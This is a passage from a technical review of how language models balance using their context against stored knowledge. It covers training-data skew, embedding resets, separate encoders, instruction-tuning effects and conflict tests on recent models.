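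Inconsistency has the opposite effect to the changing labels in the 2022 experiments, because here the context is occasionally wrong and memory is right.

By the end of training, the switch had left the model able to answer only 31.5% of questions about unfamiliar people from the biographies in its context. Its attention had gradually moved from the answer in the context to the person's name in the question, even though it had no stored facts about these people. Kim and colleagues suggest that the circuits for using context deteriorated because training no longer relied on them.

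Drawing people from a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 largely prevented this loss. The 2,500 most common people then account for about 74% of mentions, and the 2,500 rarest for less than 0.5%. The model cannot memorise the rare people well, so it has to keep using the context for them. The table shows accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training.

| Details replaced in the first biography | All people equally common | Zipfian distribution |
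|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the distribution of people was Zipfian and 1% of the details in their biographies were replaced, the model came to prefer its memory for the most common 5% of people but continued to prefer the context for the rarest 5%. Without these errors, the model mostly followed the context even when the distribution was skewed, however confident its memory was.

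The skew also had to be moderate. At an exponent of 0.5, the model's use of context declined during training. At 2, the model did not learn to recall facts reliably, because most people appeared too rarely. It also did not learn to recall facts when the data contained 100,000 or 200,000 equally common people. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but each person would also have appeared less often in a run of the same length.

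The preference created by the training data was hard to change afterwards. When the researchers doubled the output of the attention heads that contributed most to using the context, the model trained with 1% errors followed the context in 17.5% of conflicts about common people, up from 1.75%. It still gave the stored answer in about three quarters of them.

Kim and colleagues tested whether real pretraining follows a similar course, using checkpoints of several open Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on countries and their capitals. The models again learned to use context before they learned to recall capitals. When the prompt conflicted with a stored capital, their answers shifted over pretraining from the capital in the prompt to the stored one. Their accuracy on invented countries remained high. At the end of pretraining, the largest Pythia model gave the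 stored capital in 87% of conflicts and the capital in the prompt in 5%. Olmo-7B, another open model, showed a similar but weaker shift, to 55% and 39%.

This agreement is only correlational, because nobody varied the repetition, errors or skew in these models' training texts. Facts about capitals are also unusually common. The controlled experiments still give developers a reason to be careful when they clean a corpus. Removing duplicate documents would leave the repetition within each document, but removing restated facts or making all topics equally common could make a model use its context less.

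### Erasing stored associations during training

A developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and repeatedly delete part of what the model has stored. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to help models handle words they have rarely or never seen.

In "the gluck is wug", a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun without knowing the word. Anand and colleagues call this ability in a model "structural in-context learning". To test it, they replace a word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with a random vector. This removes everything the embedding had stored about the word.

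This ability can fade in ordinary language models. In three training runs of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words in text, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether a random vector was used as a noun or an adjective early in training, but its accuracy had fallen to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B also learned early in training to complete simple logical arguments about an unfamiliar token, then lost this ability while its accuracy on familiar tokens kept improving. These results show a narrow form of ICL fading during pretraining, not a general loss of context use.

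This probably happens because later layers come to depend on information in the embeddings. In a small model trained on artificial sentences, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters. New words had random vectors far from both clusters, unlike anything the model had learned to process.

Active forgetting prevents this by replacing the whole embedding table with random vectors at regular intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. Earlier researchers had used the method to make models easier to adapt to new languages. After each reset, the model has to work out a word's role from the sentence, and random vectors become a normal part of training. In the artificial task, active forgetting produced nearly perfect accuracy on unfamiliar words, but the model no longer relied on stored information about familiar ones.

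Temporary forgetting limits this drawback. The resets stop after an initial period, and the embeddings then train normally. In a version of the 2022 labelling task, Anand and colleagues reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps. The model could still use the context for new tokens, and it kept about 90% of the in-weight learning for common tokens.

The benefit was greatest for rare words. With a Zipfian exponent of 1.5, ordinary training gave high overall accuracy but nearly zero accuracy on the rarest words. Temporary forgetting made accuracy on these words almost perfect. L2 regularisation, which had preserved ICL in Singh and colleagues' experiments, did not preserve this ability.

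The length of the forgetting period needs tuning. A short period preserved structural ICL only some of the time, and a very long one had much the same effect as active forgetting. Accuracy also dropped after every reset, and by more when the word distribution was more skewed.

Forgetting did not remove the need for suitable data. In the artificial task, some words could be either nouns or adjectives. Without such words, ordinary training produced no in-context solution. This fits Musat and colleagues' formula, in which the gradient towards the induction head nearly disappears if stored associations are always right.

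The resets erase only the embeddings, but facts such as a person's place of birth may be stored largely in the feed-forward layers. The method may therefore do little to make a model follow its context on such facts. It also has not yet been used in a large pretraining run. A variant that temporarily replaces random tokens improved a pretrained GPT-2 model's performance on unfamiliar tokens, but only in one simple test.

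### Giving the context and the query separate encoders

Another option is to change the architecture so that stored knowledge and the context do not have to share the same internal vectors. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that this sharing is a source of the conflict between in-context and in-weight learning (*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, 2026). Their model, CoQE, has one encoder for individual items and another for the context.

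For a classification task, the score of label c for a query x is

score(c) = ⟨w_c, φ(x)⟩,

where φ(x) is the vector for the query and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The vector w_c represents the label. If the label appears in the context, the context encoder computes w_c from the examples there. Otherwise, the model uses a vector stored during training. New information can therefore replace a label's stored vector for one sequence without erasing it.

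Even with separate encoders, the vectors computed from the context became more like the stored ones during training, and the model stopped adapting to new labels. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the scores. The table shows accuracy on the handwritten-character task, where guessing would give 50% on the ICL test.

| Noise level | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 99.6% |
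| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

At a noise level of 5, the model was good at both using its context and answering from memory, though its accuracy from memory was about ten points lower than without noise. More noise reduced both scores. Across a range of training distributions, standard transformers tended to be good at one or the other, while CoQE was consistently good at both.

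The ICL test counted only the two labels in the context as possible answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would have output a familiar character's stored label instead if that label had also been available. A conflict test would have to include the stored label as a possible answer.

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence for the method. Chen and colleagues found that models with good ICL represented the same character differently when its label in the context changed. But they examined the final layer, where the vectors must differ if the model's answers differ. They also proved that standard attention cannot in general be written as an inner product between a context vector and a query vector, but this does not show that the mixing causes the conflict. The need for noise suggests that competition during training matters too.

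When the items were token vectors from Llama language models instead of characters, the standard transformer's ICL accuracy was about 50%. CoQE reached 65% to 80% and lost less than three points of accuracy when answering from memory. The task was still to match items with labels, so these results are not evidence about generating text.

CoQE requires a clear boundary between the context and the query, and its theory covers only single-value answers. A conversation or a long document often has no such boundary, because each sentence is both something to predict and context for the next.

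### Choosing a remedy

The table compares what a developer has to know or control with what happens to stored knowledge.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Effect on stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Inputs that remain usable in any order | Blocks most stored rules |
| Balanced queries | The cue's value in every training example | Not measured |
| Near-identical counterparts | Known cues and a way to reverse the answer | Not measured |
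| Repetition without errors | Control over each document's content | Keeps facts, but the context overrides them |
| Repetition with 1% errors and skewed frequencies | Control over content and frequencies | Keeps common facts, which override the context |
| Resetting embeddings throughout training | Associations stored mainly in the embeddings | Removes most of it |
| Resetting embeddings early in training | The same, and a well-chosen stopping point | Keeps about 90% for common tokens |
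| Separate encoders with noise | A clear boundary between context and query | Reduces accuracy from memory by about 10 points |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Chen and colleagues compared CoQE with L2 regularisation and the token-replacing variant of forgetting on the same task, and both alternatives did worse than a standard transformer. But they note that regularisation may need far more training steps, and that the forgetting method was designed for unfamiliar tokens rather than new labels.

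The three-set protocol can help narrow the choice of method. If a model answers well from memory but scores low on new items, shuffled inputs or repetition within documents are sensible options because they encourage learning from context. If only rare or unfamiliar tokens cause problems, early resets are a more direct fix and preserve more stored knowledge.

If the model scores well on new items but follows its memory when the context contradicts it, a developer should first check how often the training texts contradict themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, errors in 1% of details were enough to reverse the preference. More skew would help with rare facts but would probably not make the model follow the context on common ones.

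None of these changes protects against a misleading feature within the context. Shuffled inputs, for example, left the background of the bird pictures as informative as before. A model may therefore need a separate remedy for such cues. Balanced queries and counterparts can remove a cue of this kind, but only if the developer has identified it or covered similar cues in training.

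## Fine-tuning without losing the use of context

Most developers start from a pretrained language model that can already use its context, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset. A common form is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. Instruction tuning at first makes a model follow its context more closely, as one would expect, since many of the instructions come with a context, such as an article to summarise. This effect can later reverse.

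### Context reliance rises and then falls

Context reliance is how often a model follows its context when the context contradicts its parametric knowledge. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked it during instruction tuning. They used three open models with about seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) and three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 steps, they ran conflict tests of several kinds:

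- Biographies of 500 real people with some details swapped. In one, Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa.
- 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat. The answer appears at different points in the passages, so a model can't simply copy from the beginning.
- Famous quotations with a new ending. The prompt asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", while the model's memory favours "fonder".

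During fine-tuning on TULU, Llama 2's score on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Its score on the quotations rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Overall, context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The same rise and fall appeared with the other models and datasets.

Meanwhile, the average score on four standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, scientific reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving. A developer who chose a checkpoint by these scores would pick one long after the model's reliance on context had peaked. Even the reading test, SQuAD, doesn't reveal the decline, because its passages are mostly true and often agree with what the model has already learned.

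### Ruling out simpler causes

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline, which often began well before the model had seen every training example once. Goyal and colleagues also tested several other explanations, mostly with Llama 2 and Alpaca:

- New facts. About 5% of the Alpaca examples mention countries or their capitals, which might strengthen the model's memory of them. Without these examples, context reliance on questions about capitals still rose and fell.
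- Too few contexts. Only about 30% of the Alpaca examples include a context, but training on those alone gave the same pattern. So did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.
- Unclear prompts. The decline persisted when the test prompt told the model to answer from the context only.
- The fine-tuning method. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Updating all the weights made no difference to the pattern.

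The important factor was whether the model needed the context. Suppose a passage mentions that Einstein played the violin, and the question asks which instrument he played. The passage is redundant if the model already knows the answer. The same passage about an unknown person called Emmy is "context-critical", because the model can't answer without it.

Context can also become redundant partway through an answer. If the prompt names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the prompt to predict the first player. For the later players, the model sees the first one during training and can infer the country from him or her.

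The researchers measured how well the model predicted each training answer without the context, then discarded the 25% of examples it predicted best. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples barely reduced the model's reliance on context with Alpaca and did not reduce it with SQuAD. With Alpaca, however, the model's average score on the standard tests was lower than after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

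### Why redundant contexts push attention back

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a transformer with a single attention layer. Its input has three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The right answer is always the context token, here "Bangkok".

Let a be the share of attention on the context and 1 − a the share on the subject. Reading the context gives the right answer a score of u_c, and the stored knowledge about the subject gives it a score of u_s. The total score is a · u_c + (1 − a) · u_s. Under the paper's symmetry assumptions, each example changes the attention to the context in proportion to

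push = a · (1 − a) · (1 − p) · (u_c − u_s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the model doesn't know the fact, u_c is larger than u_s and the push is towards the context. If it knows the fact well, u_s is larger. Training then pushes attention away from the context, although the context contains the right answer.

The table uses invented numbers. There are ten possible answers, and the nine wrong ones each have a score of 0. The context gives the right answer a score of 2, while memory gives it 0 for an unknown fact and 8 for a known one.

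| Attention to the context | Push from an unknown fact | Push from a known fact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.38 | −0.09 |
| 90% | +0.11 | −0.22 |

When attention is evenly split, the model gives the known answer a probability of 94%, so the known fact has little effect on the update and the unknown fact largely determines it. At 90% attention to the context, the probability of the known answer has dropped to 60%, because the model makes little use of the stored association, which is its better source for that answer. The known fact now has the larger effect on the update, and attention moves back away from the context. Stored associations can therefore reverse the gradient towards the context, whereas in Musat and colleagues' theorem they only shrink it.

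In this example, the two pushes balance at about 76% attention. With small training steps, attention would settle there, while a large step would overshoot and the next one would go back. The theorem is similarly limited, because it covers only two steps and holds for a suitably chosen learning rate. It shows how a reversal can happen but not why a decline would last for hundreds of steps.

Another result in the paper suggests a possible reason. The theorem fixes the value matrix, which determines what attention copies. If training changes this matrix too, the model begins to memorise the answers to the context-critical examples. More examples could then become redundant as training continues. Simple recall questions, which have no context, also push the model towards the subject.

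In Llama 2, attention to the context also rose and then fell during fine-tuning. This fits the theory, but the researchers make no causal claim.

### Filtering and counterfactual examples

Discarding redundant examples worked best in these experiments, but it requires a dataset that stores the context separately from the question. Many instruction datasets mix the two in a single block of text.

Another remedy is to add counterfactual examples, in which the context is false and the target answer follows it. For instance, the context could say that the capital of Thailand is Chiang Mai, and the target answer would be "Chiang Mai". The memorized answer, Bangkok, doesn't match the target, so training on the example pushes the model's attention towards the context.

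Goyal and colleagues added examples of this kind to Alpaca, equal to 10% of the dataset. Llama 2 then followed the altered biographies much more often, but it did no better on the quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, probably because the new examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. When the added examples made up only 1% of TULU, they had little effect on context reliance or SQuAD accuracy.

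The remedy therefore seems to work mainly for conflicts that resemble the added examples. This limit matters less for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, since their conflicts have a predictable form. For this reason, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains such a system on data that includes counterfactual questions.

### The chat template

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in its context when there is no conflict. Chat models receive input in a chat template, which separates the user's text from the assistant's with special markers. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how well eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, retrieved a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text before and after instruction tuning.

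Most of the models made more errors after instruction tuning. Without the template's markers, they made far fewer, and some did better than their pretrained versions. The models had therefore kept the ability to use context but used it less when the template was present. The loss was sometimes small. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the hidden sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

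With the template, the models also attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Strengthening attention to the user's text in selected heads raised the 13B model's recall to 93.8%, closing slightly less than half of the gap, so attention explains at most part of it. The change also slightly lowered the score on DROP, a test that requires calculations with numbers from a passage.

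Wang and colleagues trace the problem to answers in the training data that barely depend on the user's text. To find the others, they measured how much attention a model gave to the user's text while processing each answer. With a threshold of 60%, 10% of the instructions in the ShareGPT dataset counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. This is a rough filter, because a model can attend to text without using it.

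Instead of removing the other examples, the researchers added an indicator token to the context-dependent ones. A user can then add the same token to a prompt to make the model focus on the supplied text. They tested this with three models and three datasets:

- Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points.
- The largest gain was in finding hidden sentences. For Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, recall rose from 34% to 70%.
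- Scores on MT-Bench, a general chat test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, rose in six combinations and fell in three. The largest drop, from 6.5 to 5.7, was in the same Llama 2 model.

The token may also teach the model other habits that the marked examples share, such as their style, especially if there are few marked examples. In the main tests, these models always received the token, so the tests don't show how the models behave when a user leaves it out. None of the tests had a context that contradicted the model's knowledge, so it is unclear whether the token would also prevent the decline that Goyal and colleagues found.

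### Learning a fact can impair its use in context

Developers also fine-tune models to teach them new facts. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) studied this with 75 hypothetical news items, each with five questions about its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and to answer one of its questions the model must compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

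Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters answered questions well when the prompt contained the news. Fine-tuning them on the news alone worked poorly. They learned much more when fine-tuned on questions and answers they had written themselves with the news in context.

But as fine-tuning stored the news in a model's weights, the model often became worse at answering the same questions with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues call this the "curse of overexposure". The stored fact and the context agree here, so the model is not simply relying on the wrong source. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning damages the circuits for in-context learning, but they could not isolate the cause.

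The effect appeared in most runs but not all, and accuracy often recovered with longer training, so a developer who sees such a drop should test later checkpoints before abandoning the run. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, however, earlier checkpoints usually followed the context better.

The format of the training data can also prevent a model from storing facts. When each training conversation stated the news before the question, the models learned almost nothing they could use later when the news was not in the context. Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing". They attribute it to the news making the answer easy to predict, which leaves little error for training to correct. This effect is the reverse of the one in Musat and colleagues' theorem, where memory hinders the use of context.

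### The cost of training with context

If context in the training data keeps a model from storing facts in its weights, the model should do worse when the context is missing. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on instructions with relevant passages and another without the passages.

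The table shows the average score on 11 question-answering datasets that provide a context, and the accuracy on one of them, NQ Conflict, whose contexts contradict stored knowledge.

| Model | Average, trained without context | Average, trained with context | Conflicts, trained without context | Conflicts, trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
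| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The models trained with passages did worse when tested without a context. The two versions of Llama 3.1 scored almost the same on general language tasks, averaging 68.4 and 68.2, so the loss was mainly in recalling facts.

The researchers then trained models on false facts, some with context passages and some without. The models trained with context memorised the false facts less strongly and forgot fewer of the true ones, probably because they could predict the false answers from the passages. Context in the training data can therefore protect existing knowledge while making new knowledge harder to store.

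For a single model, a mixture of about half contextual and half context-free examples gave the best balance. Using two separate models worked better. A simple rule sent prompts that included a passage to the model trained with context, and all other prompts to the other model. This rule checks only whether there is a passage, so it can't protect against a wrong one.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested for that danger in *Information Abundance Paradox*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the question's own field, so the amount of context stayed about the same while its relevance changed.

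With more relevant documents in training, the models became more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when there were no documents. Documents that supported a wrong answer also misled them more often. The pattern held across model sizes and fields. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction", although it would be an improvement for a system whose documents are always reliable.

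The theoretical argument is that a longer context can't increase the amount of information the weights must store to reach a given error rate, because a model could always ignore the extra text and do as well as before. This proves that a model can store less, but training may not make it do so. In experiments with small models and artificial tasks, the models relied more on the examples in the prompt when there were more of them, for simple operations on bits and strings. Their reliance did not grow for arithmetic modulo 10 and changed little for a letter-shifting cipher.

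Fine-tuning a model heavily on tasks that depend on a context can also weaken its other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on such tasks made its answers more faithful to the context but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. The paper also found a considerable drop among responses of similar length, so shorter answers were not the only reason.

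These results and the decline on the context-only part of Alpaca can both hold, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models and did not track context reliance during training. A model trained with context can finish training relying on it much more than a model trained without it, but less than it did at its own peak. The type of context may also matter. Documents that help with difficult specialist questions often contain information the model lacks, so they are more likely to be context-critical than a passage about a famous person.

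### Which weights to update

A developer can also protect the use of context by changing only some of the weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses this for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function. The model predicts a number y from an input x with d coordinates, where y = θ · x plus noise, and each task has its own vector θ.

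The pretrained model learns θ from examples in the prompt. The matrix that combines queries and keys compares each example's input with the new input, and the value matrix passes on the example's answer. With no examples, the model has no information about θ and predicts zero.

Fine-tuning then teaches the model one target task, θ₀, without examples in the prompt. If training can change all the attention weights, one optimal solution stores θ₀ in the value matrix and removes the comparison between inputs. Given n examples (x_i, y_i), this model predicts

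ŷ = [θ₀ · x + Σ (θ₀ · x_i + y_i / w)] / (n + 1),

where w is a positive constant. With no examples, the prediction is θ₀ · x, which is as good as possible. With 19 examples, the model divides this correct answer by 20 and adds terms that have nothing to do with the new input. As the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches zero, even on the target task.

Fine-tuning only the value matrix preserves the comparison between inputs. The table shows the resulting mean squared errors for d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1 and a target task whose noise-free answers have a variance of 1. The last two columns assume unlimited examples. In the opposite task, every noise-free answer has the reverse sign, so the examples in the prompt contradict the stored rule.

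| Weights fine-tuned | No examples | Examples of the target task | Examples of the opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, also trained on prompts with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Updating only the value matrix sacrifices some accuracy on prompts without examples, but the model can still learn a contradictory task from its prompt. Adding prompts with examples of the target task to the fine-tuning data slightly improves performance on that task but worsens it on others.

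In simulations with 20 examples per prompt, trained linear attention models closely matched these predictions. Models with two attention heads, which the theory does not fully cover, behaved similarly.

The evidence from real language models is more limited. Lee, Sohn and Lee fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the humanities questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy without examples but reduced it with seven examples in the prompt. Updating only the value matrices gave a similar improvement without examples and preserved accuracy with them. Also training on prompts with examples improved results further in the humanities but reduced accuracy with examples in science and technology. These results agree with the theory, but they come from one small model that had probably already been instruction-tuned. MMLU is also a weak test of context use, because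 its examples mainly show the format and the model still has to recall the facts.

Other researchers have tried updating different parts of the network, with different aims.

| Weights updated | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Goyal and colleagues | Followed the context more on invented events, but not on biographies or quotations |
| Values | Lee, Sohn and Lee | Kept the ability to learn from examples in the prompt |
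| All attention weights | Uzunoglu and colleagues | More accurate with supporting documents, but more easily misled by false ones |
| Feed-forward layers | Uzunoglu and colleagues | More accurate without documents and harder to mislead |

The methods in the first two rows seem to conflict. Goyal and colleagues froze the value matrices to keep them from memorising more facts, whereas Lee, Sohn and Lee froze the queries and keys to protect the comparison between inputs. Neither paper compares the two methods on knowledge conflicts. Goyal and colleagues proved that attention can move back to the subject when only the queries and keys are trained, which is a reason for caution about that method.

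The last two rows suggest that updating the attention weights may help a system that should follow reliable documents, while updating the feed-forward layers may work better for one that often has to answer without documents. The experiments used only the three smallest Qwen3 models and one kind of question.

### Incidental features of post-training data

A fine-tuned model may also respond to a feature of the prompt that its developers never meant to matter. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, combines many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn accidental links between the style of these datasets and the behaviours they teach.

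When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It also answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never in 20 attempts at "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model could clearly do the addition, so the wording must have triggered the denial.

The cause is easier to find in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. One dataset trains it to challenge false assumptions, and about 250 of the examples are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding similar questions with true assumptions, made the model reject true assumptions less often, while it still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

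Other cues in the Tülu 3 data affected how the model approached a task:

- The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, and 85% of these uses come from a single programming dataset. The model sometimes responded to formal language with unrequested code.
- In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Many of its answers use a Python tool that the model can't actually run. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.
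- Some data-extraction exercises require very short answers. When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, the model wrote 70% less and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little.

These links are shortcuts because the word "elucidate" predicts a programming task in the training data but not in ordinary conversation. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned such links. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

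Adding context made the unwanted behaviour less common. Murray and colleagues placed example conversations before the questions about inventions. Examples of correct answers reduced the false denials most, but unrelated conversations also helped. Even examples of the model rejecting false claims led to fewer false denials than asking the question alone. Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour in detail, also greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

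The researchers suggest that the extra text helps by making the prompt less like the short training examples that taught the behaviour. Even unrelated text helped, so the improvement doesn't show that the model understood the context and corrected its mistake. A developer should test a fine-tuned model both with and without its usual system prompt, because a long prompt can hide a shortcut that returns when a user asks a short question.

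## Checking a finished language model

People who use a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data to count the rare items or contradictions, so they have to test the model itself. The usual method is a conflict test, in which the context contradicts a fact the model probably knows. Two of the best-known studies of this kind seem to disagree.

### Stubborn models and receptive models

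Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. Their measure was

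memorisation ratio = stored answers / (stored answers + answers from the altered passage).

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, although they were common. For their main models, the researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an older language model, on questions people had typed into a search engine. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

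Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found the opposite in eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model questions without any passage and kept only the answers it gave consistently. ChatGPT then wrote fluent passages supporting a different answer to each question. When the prompt contained two such passages and no other evidence, the memorisation ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other subjects from Wikidata.

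### What the wording explains

Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names, and the models were then much more likely to keep their stored answers. In one example, the altered sentence called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

A passage with a swapped name often contains other clues to the original answer. A newly written passage has no such clues and can add support for the new answer. One such passage, which makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website and places the royal palace in Néma. Comparing the two kinds of passage therefore doesn't show whether the missing clues or the added support matters more.

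Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect in 31 open models. When they replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain this. Placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the sentence from 29% to 93%, but lowered it for many models from other families.

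The two original studies also differ in how the models were prepared. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on many of the questions they tested. In one of their experiments, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. Training with passages that were less relevant to the questions raised the ratio, presumably because the model learned that its passages were often useless. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6% when they added altered passages and matching answers to the training data.

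So the models that ignored their context had been trained on the answers, and the passages that contradicted those answers still contained traces of the truth. Without these two conditions, models more often follow the context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B preferred the context's answer on 88% of items with swapped names and 98% of items with fluent passages. The two sets contain different questions, so the ten-point gap is only a rough measure of the effect of wording.

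### Five models in May 2026

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five more recent models on 450 questions from PopQA. For each question, a single confident sentence stated a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The sentence appeared in three kinds of prompt:

- Alone: the false sentence comes directly before the question.
- Reminder: the same message first tells the model what it answered earlier.
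- Conversation: the model's earlier answer appears as its own reply. The user then mentions that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and repeats the question.

The table shows how often each model was right without any context, and how often it gave the false answer in each kind of prompt.

| Model | Right without context | Alone | Reminder | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
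| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

A single sentence changed nearly every answer, even without a fluent passage to support it. Most models changed their answers less often when they had already given one in the conversation. But that prompt, unlike the other two, also mentions a disagreement, so having already answered may explain only part of the drop. DeepSeek's 53.4% also needs careful reading, because the model kept its stored answer in only about a fifth of the conversations and gave neither answer in about a quarter.

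The second column shows that Claude and GPT-5.5 failed to answer many of the questions correctly without context, and a model may be more likely to repeat a false answer when it can't produce the right one. This doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result. With a reminder, it gave the false answer to 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly without context and 98.3% of the others. The corresponding rates for Llama were 56.6% and 83.0%, a large difference.

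The models also gave the false answer less often when the subject was well known. The study divided the questions into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In the conversations, Claude gave the false answer to 95.3% of the questions in the least popular group and 71.7% in the most popular one. GPT-5.5's rates were similar, at 94.6% and 71.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. Across the five models, the odds of a false answer fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7. When the false sentence appeared alone, popularity had a clear effect only on Llama.

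*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the contradiction between the two older studies to the quality of their false evidence. Its experiments used only short, confident sentences, so they don't test this explanation.

### Popularity and training frequency

Page views are a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, which outsiders can't count for a commercial model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) gives the proxy some support by relating GPT-3's accuracy to the popularity of a question's subject. But page views measure readership, which can differ from how often a fact appeared in training. For example, a film's page may attract many readers after the model's training has ended. A famous person's page also covers many facts, some of which may rarely appear elsewhere.

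Fouilhé and colleagues used a different proxy, the frequency of country names in a large collection of texts, and tested whether models were more likely to keep the stored capitals of frequently mentioned countries. The effect was clear in only 17 of the 31 models. It was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which may have been trained on so much text that they learned even the rarer capitals well. The proxy may also be a poor match for Qwen's training data.

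Popularity is still useful for choosing a varied set of questions. Asking a model the question without any context is a better way to find out whether it knows a specific fact.

### Newer questions and different instructions

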